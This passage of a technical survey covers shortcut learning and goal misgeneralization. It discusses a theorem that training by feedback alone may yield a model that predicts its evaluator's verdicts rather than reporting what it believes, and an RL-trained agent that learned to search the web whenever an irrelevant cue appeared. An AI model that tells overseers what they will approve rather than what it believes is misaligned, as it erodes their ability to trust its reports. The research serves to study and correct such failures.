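In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on training by feedback alone. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a second goal that diverges badly from it on new distributions. A training method that may return any agent that is optimal in training may then return one that pursues the second goal on those distributions.

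They apply this to training a system to report what it believes. For example, a model might learn to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's verdicts, all of which happen to be right. Saying whether the code is correct and predicting the engineer's verdict then earn the same reward, but the two differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to see. The result is stronger if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn. In that case, every fully capable agent ends up predicting the evaluator.

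The first result shows only what may happen. The theorem gives no probability, and it assumes a training method that is indifferent among all agents that do equally well in training. Gradient descent is not indifferent, as the stacked pictures show, but it need not favour the intended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues likewise attribute the outcome to a network's built-in biases and to chance.

Concept extrapolation is consistent with the theorem because it adds information that the feedback lacks. In CoinRun, this information was unlabelled recordings of new levels and a person's choice between two pictures, which was easy because anyone can tell a coin from a wall. For the code model, the two candidates differ only on programs that the engineer misjudges, so asking the engineer to choose would favour the wrong one. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system describe the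 world with the same variables. Armstrong is largely concerned with cases where that assumption fails, so there are difficulties beyond those that Friedl and colleagues prove.

### Agents that use tools

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) provides newer evidence on shortcuts in agents. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could search the web or run Python code, on 500 factual questions, where search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where Python is more useful. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions. After training, they added the cue to mathematics problems and measured how often the agent searched the web.

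| Cue | DeepMath problems: search rate with cue / without | GSM8K problems: search rate with cue / without |
|---|---|---|
| Tag naming a web index | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| Instruction on how to format the answer | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Tag reading "reference" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

An agent can search needlessly, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so a test that checks only answers can miss this shortcut. The formatting instruction also lowered accuracy, from 57.4% to 48.8% on DeepMath and from 93.4% to 81.6% on GSM8K, although it had made much less difference before training.

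Adding cues that suggested programming to the mathematics problems caused no comparable rise in needless Python calls. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed flat on mathematics. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. The meaning of the cue also matters, since needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points when they put the programming cues on the factual questions instead. The shortcut also required a strong correlation between cue and task. For the formatting cue, it was clear when the cue accompanied the search task at least 80% of the time and largely vanished at 70%.

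To fix this, they changed the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the reward was one point for a correct answer minus half a point for each unnecessary call. Search rates on the mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy stayed about the same.

It is not obvious why this worked. In training, the cue appeared only on factual questions, where search is usually the right tool, so a rule such as "search when you see the cue" should rarely have triggered the penalty. Perhaps the judge marked many factual searches as unnecessary and the agent learned to search less. The published results for the new reward cover only the mathematics problems, so they can't rule this out. The remedy also requires a judge that can already identify which tool a question needs.

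Each result comes from a single training run of 30 steps. Misgeneralization has been observed in larger models than the remedies have been tested on. Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, misgeneralized from examples in its prompt and asked needless questions. Shah, Varma and colleagues also count InstructGPT, which gave informative answers even when these were harmful. The largest model used to test ACE had a billion parameters and acted as a classifier, while the largest used to test the necessity reward had 7 billion. Neither paper tests its method on an agent that pursues a goal over many steps, which is the case that goal misgeneralization was meant to describe.

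## Choosing or combining the predictors

After training a set of diverse predictors, someone must still decide which of them to use. Benoit and colleagues consider training the more critical step, because no choice can help if none of the predictors has learned the core feature. But even if one has, users still need to identify it, and the labelled training data usually isn't enough for that.

### The same pictures, two tasks

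Teney and colleagues point out that the training photographs in Biased Activity Recognition (BAR) could also be used to train a classifier of places, without changing any labels. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would not help distinguish the task of recognizing activities from that of recognizing places.

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal version of this argument. Its example has two features, which can be thought of as the shape and colour of a digit. The data come from two environments, meaning parts of the data collected under different conditions, such as at two hospitals. The data could have arisen in two ways. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

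| Account | Environment | Shape agrees | Colour agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is the core feature | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape is the core feature | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Colour is the core feature | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour is the core feature | 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either, environments pooled | 1 and 2 | 75% | 85% |

When the environments are mixed in equal parts, the two accounts produce exactly the same data. Both features are right on 63.75% of examples, only colour on 21.25%, only shape on 11.25% and neither on 3.75%. Someone who knows which environment each example came from can tell the accounts apart, because the core feature agrees with the label equally often in every environment.

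Lin and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Whatever the pooled data look like, a different process could have produced them in which the core features include part of the original shortcut. They also built both versions as image datasets, in which the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test. Test accuracy in percent was:

| Method | Shape is core | Colour is core |
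|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL (guesses the environments) | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimization, told the environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM shown only the core feature | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL trains an ordinary model first and uses it to divide the data into environments. This works only if that model relies on the shortcut. When colour was the core feature, the assumption was false and EIIL learned shape instead. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of success, but a method can still succeed when its built-in bias happens to suit the task.

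Held-out data from the training distribution can't supply the missing information. In this example, colour predicts the label correctly more often than shape does under both accounts, so a validation set would favour the colour model even when colour is the shortcut. Teney and colleagues found something similar on the tumour slides of Camelyon17, where classifiers' accuracy on slides from the training hospitals was not correlated with their accuracy on slides from either new hospital.

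### A few labels from after the shift

The most direct side information is a small set of labelled examples from the new distribution. DivDis uses 16 such labels by default to choose among its heads. Lee and colleagues compare two ways of picking the images to label. Random querying picks them at random, which lets people label them before training. Active querying adds up the differences between the heads' predictions on each image and picks the images with the largest totals.

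Active querying needs fewer labels because images on which the heads agree give no help in choosing between them. On the stacked pictures, a single actively chosen label was enough to find the better of two heads, while random querying needed about 32. Lee and colleagues also derive a number of random labels that is always enough. To find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, it suffices to have

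m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. If several heads are close together, the same number guarantees a head within Δ of the best one. The next table applies the formula with δ = 0.05 (the figures are calculated here and do not come from the paper).

| Number of predictors | Gap | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 36 |
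| 2 | 10 points | 877 |
| 64 | 50 points | 63 |
| 64 | 10 points | 1,570 |
| 64 | 1.3 points | about 93,000 |

Choosing among many predictors takes only a few more labels than choosing among a few, but telling apart predictors with similar accuracy takes many more. The formula is cautious. The two heads on the stacked pictures were roughly 25 points apart, for which it gives about 140 labels, but 32 were enough. Both trends should still hold in practice.

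Lee and colleagues also varied the number of labels from 4 to 128 on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the shortcut always predicts the label in training. They compared DivDis with two other ways of using the same labels: adding the labelled examples to an ordinary model's training set, and retraining only the last layer on them (Deep Feature Reweighting). DivDis with 4 labels beat both methods with 128, partly because choosing between two trained heads takes far less information than learning new weights. DivDis also had the advantage of training on unlabelled images from the shifted distribution, which the other two methods did not use.

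Extra labels stop helping DivDis once it has found the best head, since they don't change the head. Retraining can keep improving with more labels, so it may be the better use of a few thousand. Fewer than 1,000 labels were enough to choose a head, even on Camelyon17.

### Inspection, environments and counterfactual pairs

A person can sometimes choose a predictor without any new labels. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the image regions behind a prediction, on the two heads trained on stacked pictures. One head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, even on a training image for which both gave the same answer, so someone who wanted a vehicle classifier could choose the right head from that one image. Six further pictures were just as clear. They suggest automating the comparison between highlighted regions and objects for datasets that include object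 outlines, as ImageNet and COCO partly do, but did not test this.

Inspection works well here because the two features occupy separate halves of the picture. A map of regions would be much less useful for distinguishing a digit's colour from its shape, since both are in the same pixels. In their work on questions about photographs, Teney and colleagues also note that a model's understanding of a task may be incomprehensible to people.

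Invariant risk minimization uses several training environments as side information. Two were enough in the example with shape and colour, but the theory can require many more. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance (2023)* uses a condition for linear models with d feature dimensions that requires more than d − r + d/r environments, where r is a whole number smaller than d. With ten dimensions, this means more than 19 environments for r = 1 and more than 7 for r = 5. The environments must also differ enough from one another. If the shortcut is right on every example in every environment, as the digit is in the stacked pictures, knowing the environments does not help.

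When nobody has recorded the environments, Lin and colleagues propose inferring them from an extra variable that comes with each example, such as the time or place of collection. Their method minimizes

R(shared) + λ Σ_k [R_k(shared) − R_k(own_k)]

Here R is the average loss, R_k is the loss on environment k, "shared" is one classifier for all environments, and own_k is a classifier fitted to environment k alone. The bracket is zero when the shared classifier is the best one for every environment. The method divides the examples to make the sum as large as possible, and learns features that make it small. Lin and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions on the extra variable, and report results comparable to those of invariant risk minimization with the true environments.

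*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves that, for data made up of nodes and links, two different sets of environments can have the same pooled distribution, so any algorithm fails on one of them. In its experiments, two methods that infer environments from the data alone did worse than ERM. An extra variable could help in principle, but for such data it is often unavailable or expensive, and checking whether it meets the conditions requires further assumptions.

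Counterfactual pairs are examples that differ in only one respect, such as the same climber on rock and on ice. A model that uses the climber gives both pictures the same label, while one that uses the background may not. Teney and colleagues list such pairs among the ways to choose a model but didn't test them, so they give no measurement of how many pairs are needed. In principle, one good pair can separate two models, much as one actively chosen label does. The closest experiment tuned SIFER on stacked pictures with one half randomized. Whoever makes such data must already have identified the core feature to know what to alter.

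### Averaging the predictors

Averaging all the predictors avoids having to choose one, and it works when their mistakes differ enough to cancel out. The average of the diversified classifiers beat a typical member on BAR, and the average of the SED models beat every member on ImageNet-A. The shift did not lead most of the members to a wrong answer in either case.

On PACS, averaging the diversified models did slightly worse than picking one at random (82.5% against 82.9%). On the four-image collages, Teney and colleagues report that simple averaging failed completely. This is probably because more of the models rely on the easy digits than on the vehicles, and the models that rely on digits are more confident. Suppose a digit reader produces logits of 5 or −5 and a vehicle recognizer produces 2 or −2. When the digit is misleading, one digit reader outweighs two vehicle recognizers, 5 to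 4. Simplicity bias can therefore affect the average even when half or more of the models have avoided it.

The remedies all reintroduce some choice of predictors or features. Teney and colleagues stress that pooling the pixels used by their best models differs from an ensemble, because it combines chosen features instead of votes, so a digit-reading model that was not chosen has no influence. Another option is to drop unsuitable members, as with the attention heads of diversified vision transformers. Deep Feature Reweighting goes further and learns a weight for each feature, but needs more labels. Teney and colleagues also suggest training a "basis" of simple predictors and searching for the best combination, but leave this to future work.

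### Is the choice part of the method?

Researchers disagree about how to score a method that produces many predictors. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. It holds that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and needs its own assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data. It asks researchers to label results chosen on the test distribution as oracle results, and to limit access to the test data.

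They backed this up by training 45,900 networks for the first release of the DomainBed benchmark, covering nine methods and seven datasets. They compared three selection rules:

1. Choose the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
2. Leave out one training environment at a time, and choose the settings that do best on the one left out.
3. Choose on data from the test environment, with at most 20 settings per method and no early stopping.

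Under each rule, no method beat ERM by more than one point on average. The choice of rule mattered more on Colored MNIST, where ERM scored 52.0% and invariant risk minimization 51.8% under the first rule, 34.2% and 36.3% under the second, and 58.5% and 70.2% under the third. Invariant risk minimization thus clearly beat ERM only under the third rule, which lets the person tuning it look at the test environment. The limit is on the number of settings tried, so each try can still use the labels of a large validation set.

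Teney and colleagues instead report the best model in each set as judged on the test data. They argue that training and selection are separate problems, and that the best model's score is what a perfect selection rule would achieve, even one not yet invented. They also think other published results depend on test data more than they appear to, since researchers rarely publish methods that fail to improve test accuracy, and few are likely to have avoided looking at it during development. They see their own approach as making the selection explicit.

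Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends partly on the size of the accuracy gaps between models. On the collages, the best diversified models were tens of points above chance on blocks that ordinary models ignored. An oracle score is a good measure there of whether training found the feature, and a modest number of labels would be enough to find the model. On PACS, the oracle score is much harder to use. The best diversified model beat the best ordinary one by 1.3 points, but a randomly picked diversified model beat a randomly picked ordinary one by 0.9. The best diversified model was another 1.3 points above a randomly picked diversified one, and the formula's guarantee of closing that gap requires the 93,000 labels in the table above. A set of 64 models also far exceeds the 20 tries that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow.

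The same problem is easier to miss in methods that train a single model. Someone who runs such a method with 20 settings and keeps the one that does best on shifted data has in effect trained 20 predictors and chosen among them with side information. The CelebA results for spectral decoupling and SIFER used group labels in this way. Lee and colleagues show how much this matters by comparing worst-group accuracy, in percent, after tuning for worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels, and after tuning for average accuracy.

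| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |
| DivDis | 85.6 | 81.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice lose between 24 and 53 points when tuned without group labels. However, Just Train Twice lost nothing on Waterbirds in experiments by Puli and colleagues. DivDis depends much less on the tuning data, but on CelebA it scores far below what the other two reach with group labels.

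## Whether reliance moves to another shortcut

A model that does well on waterbirds photographed over land may have learned to recognize birds, or it may use some other cue that the test images preserve. Results on the Waterbirds benchmark can't distinguish these cases, because its test images deliberately vary only the background. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built benchmarks with several shortcuts at once and found that many remedies for one shortcut made models rely more on another.

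### Cars, backgrounds and fire hydrants

The UrbanCars dataset consists of composite pictures, each with a car in the centre, a scene behind it and a second object to its right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as vans and trucks. City cars usually appear with alleys and fire hydrants, and country cars with forest roads and cows. The scene and the second object are both shortcuts, and each matches the label in 95% of the 8,000 training pictures, independently of the other. Only about 20 pictures (0.25%) have a scene and an object that both conflict with the label.

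The table gives accuracy in percent on data distributed like the training set, and how many percentage points it changes when the background, the object or both point to the wrong class. For Just Train Twice and EIIL, the number of epochs (passes through the data) refers to the training of the first, ordinary model.

| Method | Training-like data | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
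|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3 | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2 | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, 1 epoch | 95.5 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, 2 epochs | 95.5 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
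| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With a starting model trained for one epoch, EIIL scored 91.3% on pictures with a misleading background, against 82.3% for standard training (ERM). On pictures with a misleading object, it scored 70.8%, against 86.4% for ERM. A benchmark that varied only the background would not have shown this second result, and EIIL would have looked like a success.

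Li and colleagues traced these reversals to the order in which ordinary training learns the shortcuts. After one epoch, a network's predictions matched the background's class on 82.6% of the validation pictures and the object's class on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. A method that learns from the mistakes of a one-epoch model therefore corrects mainly for the background, while one that waits another epoch corrects mainly for the object. Adding a second network to Learning from Failure, so that each network could find a different shortcut, did not help, and that version did slightly worse than ERM whichever shortcut was misleading.

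In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues tested only one method that acts on simplicity bias itself, spectral decoupling. It roughly halved the drop in accuracy when both shortcuts misled, and it did not increase reliance on either one. But it barely changed reliance on the background, and accuracy with both shortcuts misleading was still only 61%. According to the supplement, they chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation pictures, using labels for both shortcuts, so someone who didn't know about the fire hydrants could not have tuned it this way.

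They did not test feature reconstruction, the feature sieve (SIFER), OrthoP, CMID or any of the diversification methods. SIFER checks for easily decoded features throughout training, so it might catch both shortcuts, but this is untested. For diversification, the closest evidence comes from the four-image collages, where the set of models covered all four blocks but no single model did.

### A watermark in ImageNet

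Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, but none of its validation photographs of cartons do. They added a similar watermark to every validation image to make ImageNet-W. A ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Larger models and models trained on more data lost less accuracy, but the watermark affected all of them. CLIP, which learns from images and captions collected from the web, still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, possibly because its training images include watermarked cartons too.

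The evidence that one shortcut replaces another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. Adding restyled images, which make texture uninformative, cut the accuracy drop on such images from 69.4 to 64.0 points. The watermark's effect on carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points, which they count as increased reliance on the watermark. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the 6-point increase amounts to three photographs. The watermark's effect on overall accuracy hardly changed (25.4 and 25.9 points).

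Spectral decoupling stayed within 0.7 points of ERM on every ImageNet measure. This is weak evidence about the method, because the researchers retrained only the last layer and used a penalty of 0.0001 after finding that 0.1 gave poor results.

A vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion images showed a clearer trade-off. With only a linear classifier trained on top, its accuracy dropped 19.8 points on drawings and other renditions, compared with 50.4 points for the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone. But changed backgrounds lowered its accuracy by 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet model.

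Li and colleagues propose a remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, that starts from a list of known shortcuts. It creates edited training images for each shortcut and trains a separate last layer on each kind of edit, plus one on the originals. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change an image shows and weights the last layers accordingly. The method did best on UrbanCars when the background or both shortcuts were misleading, but somebody had to name both shortcuts, and making the edits required outlines of the cars and objects. Li and colleagues consider these requirements reasonable because removing unknown shortcuts without further assumptions is impossible in theory.

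### Why removing one shortcut exposes another

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Ali Alavi derives the exact condition for this effect in a linear model. The data have one core feature and several shortcuts, all independent of one another given the label. Edits to the training images, such as swapping backgrounds at random, turn some shortcuts into noise and leave the others intact. With unlimited data, a feature that is right with probability ρ then has the salience

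s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

The trained model gives the edited shortcuts no weight. When the core feature is right, the model's margin is

M = s_core + (sum of s over unedited shortcuts that are right) − (sum of s over unedited shortcuts that mislead)

and the prediction is correct when M is positive.

Suppose the background and the object are each right 95% of the time, as in UrbanCars, and the core feature is right 90% of the time. The saliences are 2.94, 2.94 and 2.20. The rule then gives these margins (the example is illustrative and does not come from the paper):

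| Shortcuts edited | Neither misleads | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.09 | 2.20 | 2.20 | −3.69 |
| Object | 5.14 | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Editing out the object makes the model fail on images where only the background is misleading. Before the edit, the object's effect cancelled the background's, so the core feature determined the prediction. After the edit, the background outweighs the core feature. In general, the model goes from right to wrong on a group of images exactly when the group's margin before the edit was positive but no larger than the salience of the shortcut just edited out.

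The worst group can't be hurt in this way. All the unedited shortcuts mislead there, so its margin is the core feature's salience minus all of theirs, and each further edit raises it. Editing every shortcut is also unnecessary if the core feature outweighs the shortcuts that remain. With a core feature that is right 96% of the time (salience 3.18), editing either the object or the background would be enough.

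The UrbanCars results fit this account. Every remedy in the table did better than ERM when both shortcuts misled, even the ones that increased reliance on one of them. CutMix, a standard technique that pastes patches of one picture into another, did worse than ERM, but the rule doesn't cover it because it removes no shortcut. A misleading background lowered accuracy by 15.3 points with ERM and 45.0 with CutMix. When both shortcuts misled, accuracy fell by 69.2 points with ERM and 86.5 with CutMix.

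By the same arithmetic, methods that remove the simplest feature are risky. If that feature is the core one, removing it takes s_core out of every margin, and the model fails wherever the misleading shortcuts outweigh the helpful ones. This applies the rule to a case Alavi does not analyse. The theory also assumes complete removal, whereas a method like SIFER weakens features gradually. In simulations where half the training examples were edited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

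### How large the effect is

Alavi checked the rule on the images of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, training a ResNet-18 from scratch for each of the 16 combinations of edits. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average in groups where the newly edited shortcut had been helping and another shortcut still misled the network. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. The edits also did not make the network robust to unedited shortcuts. When the images contained four more shortcuts, editing the first four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the new ones misled the network.

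The effect was much smaller on photographs. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Editing out the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and editing out the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% under ERM to 93.4% with the background edited out, 85.8% with the watermark edited out and 98.2% with both. The bird itself is a strong signal for a pretrained network, so the network loses little accuracy when one shortcut is removed. The network trained from scratch on cats and dogs had a much weaker core feature, which gave only about 73% accuracy on its own.

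Automatic edits can also change the core feature by mistake. Suppose an edit replaces a waterbird with a landbird but keeps the label "waterbird" and the watermark. Only the watermark now matches the label, so the network learns to rely on it instead of the bird. When 5% of the edits had this error and the watermark was not edited, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In a simulation with noise-free linear data, a single such error among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero as soon as the model fitted it.

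The proposed procedure, PEEL, tries to guard against both problems:

1. Propose edits that might remove a shortcut, such as swapping the background or erasing a watermark.
2. Measure how much each kind of edit changes the model's margins, and keep those that change them more than harmless edits such as mirroring.
3. Audit a random sample of the remaining edits, and discard any kind that too often alters the object itself.
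4. Retrain on edited images, penalizing different predictions for an image and its edited version, and repeat until no edit has a significant effect.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting use group labels, and PEEL does not. For the last row, a language model proposed the edits based on the network's mistakes, and an image editor made them.

| Method | Waterbirds with watermark | UrbanCars | CelebA |
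|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.5 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| Group DRO | 85.6 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 89.6 | 86.9 | 89.9 |
| PEEL, exact edits | 98.2 | 94.1 | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 78.9 | 72.0 | 42.8 |

Exact edits are possible only because these pictures are composites whose parts can be swapped. Generated edits often left the shortcut in place. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background, and on CelebA the method did no better than ERM. PEEL has so far shown that perfect knowledge of the shortcuts would help a lot, but that current editors fall well short of supplying it.

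The paper is a single-author preprint. Alavi states that AI tools helped draft the proofs and that a model-based review checked them, so the numerical checks matter more than usual. Those checks agree closely with the theory. In simulations of the linear model, the rule and the fitted models differed on 0.39% of 7,680 comparisons, all near ties. The experiments include no methods that target simplicity bias, not even spectral decoupling.

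### Comparisons by outsiders

An earlier comparison, *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021), tested seven methods, including spectral decoupling, on CelebA, GQA-OOD (questions about photographs, with separate scores for rare answers) and Biased MNIST (digit images with seven sources of bias). It varied how many of the biases the methods had labels for and which distribution the tuning data came from. Models trained with these methods relied on unlabelled biases and performed poorly when there were many biases at once. Their performance also depended heavily on the tuning data, as in the DomainBed results.

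Such comparisons are rare. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, attributes this partly to research groups using different terms for the same problem and assuming different knowledge about the shortcut. It adds that the usual evaluation tests only whether a model avoids one known shortcut, not whether it uses anything relevant to the task.

How two shortcuts combine is poorly understood outside linear models. In *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a remedy for shortcut learning in Transformers, accuracy with several shortcuts present sometimes fell between the accuracies with each shortcut alone. *MiMu* hypothesizes that a weak shortcut shifts some of the model's reliance away from a strong one, but calls the interaction unknown.

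### When the simple feature is the right one

So far the shortcut has mostly been the simple feature. Marty and colleagues also study the opposite case, in which simplicity bias protects the network. Each of their images contains a coloured digit and a small watermark, which is a shortcut more complex than the digit. The watermarks are drawn from a bank of random patterns, and each training environment has its own bank. A network that memorizes the patterns can therefore work out which environment an image comes from and predict the label better than from the digit alone, but this advantage disappears in a new environment.

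With three features, the trade-off between a rule's complexity and its total training error gives two switching points. Suppose, for illustration, that colour takes 200 bits to learn, the digit 1,000 and the watermarks 10,000, and that the rules leave avoidable errors of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.01 bits per example. The network should switch from colour to the digit at 800 / 0.20 = 4,000 examples, and from the digit to the watermarks at 9,000 / 0.09 = 100,000. Between these sizes it relies on the digit, which is the core feature. Increasing the training set beyond 100,000 examples makes the network less robust because it then relies on the watermarks.

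Small networks behaved this way. In the watermark experiment, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then declined as networks came to rely on the watermarks. Across all experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The researchers estimated a feature's complexity by training a network on data where only that feature was informative and summing its excess errors before it learned the feature. By this measure, simple features are the ones networks learn quickly, which makes the result less surprising. Predicting the choice between features from how fast networks learn each one alone is still a real test. The theory assumes each rule uses one kind of feature, but real networks used a blend of both around each switching point.

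A method that pushes networks away from the simplest predictor would be harmful on such data, because it would make them rely less on the digit and more on the watermarks. Testing on held-out data from the training environments would not reveal the harm.

### When a saturated shortcut helps

A shortcut can also lose its influence without any remedy. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) trained small Transformers to predict whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. The shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. Chou and Hoang varied how often the shortcut agreed with the label in training, and tested the models on sequences where it was always wrong. The table shows the share of 30 runs in which a model got all of these test sequences right at some point in training.

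| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

They explain this by the same shrinking slopes that cause gradient starvation. Once the network predicts well from the largest number, the 90% of examples that fit the shortcut have almost no loss and little effect on the weights. The other 10% are still misclassified and dominate the updates. In the two-layer model, the minority's gradient was about 17 times the majority's at the end of training, though this varied widely between runs. In the stacked pictures, the digit always matches the label, so there is no minority to dominate the updates.

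A large minority gradient isn't enough by itself. In the one-layer model, the minority gradient was about nine times the majority gradient, but no run succeeded. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational. Stronger weight decay made success less stable, and 15 of 21 successful two-layer runs later fell back towards the shortcut.

In the 50% row, the largest number gives no information about the label, so the two-layer models failed because they did not learn the sum, not because they relied on a shortcut. An imbalance in either direction helped on a related task, predicting the sum's remainder after division by three. There, 93% of the two-layer, two-head runs succeeded when the shortcut was right 15% of the time, none when it was right 33% of the time (chance), and 90% when it was right 50% of the time. The experiments may therefore mainly show that a correlated cue helps a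 network learn a hard problem. Chou and Hoang take them as a warning against balancing the data, but they did not test group reweighting, and balancing has worked much better on photographs. On UrbanCars, for example, Group DRO with labels for both shortcuts cut the drop in accuracy when both were misleading from 69.2 to 16.4 points.

### Decodable, used and accurate

Papers on shortcuts often conflate three results: a classifier can predict the core feature from a network's activations, the network uses that feature, and the network's accuracy on shifted data improves.

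Retraining only the last layer tests whether a network has learned a feature that its predictions don't rely on. On Waterbirds with a watermark, Alavi took a pretrained network fine-tuned with ERM and retrained its last layer on edited images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 95.7%, so the network already represented the birds well, but its last layer gave too much weight to the shortcuts. On cats and dogs, the same procedure applied to a network trained from scratch reached only 19.0%, against 71.3% when the whole network was retrained, so that network had not learned the core feature in a form the last layer could use.

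Whether a model uses a feature also doesn't always indicate how accurate it is. In the linear model, the core feature's weight is the same whichever shortcuts have been edited, but the prediction when both mislead changes from wrong to right. A randomization test could therefore confirm that a model uses the core feature even though the model still fails whenever the shortcuts outweigh it. With spectral decoupling on Colored MNIST, accuracy rose sharply, but the colour-only test showed that the network still used the colour.

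EIIL's results on UrbanCars show that accuracy can also improve partly because the model moved to a second shortcut that the test leaves intact. Detecting this requires a test in which every known shortcut misleads, alone and in combination. The number of combinations doubles with each shortcut, so four shortcuts already give 16 groups. For most methods that target simplicity bias, published results cover accuracy under one shift, sometimes with a randomization test of two features. Spectral decoupling is the only one of these methods included in the UrbanCars results above.
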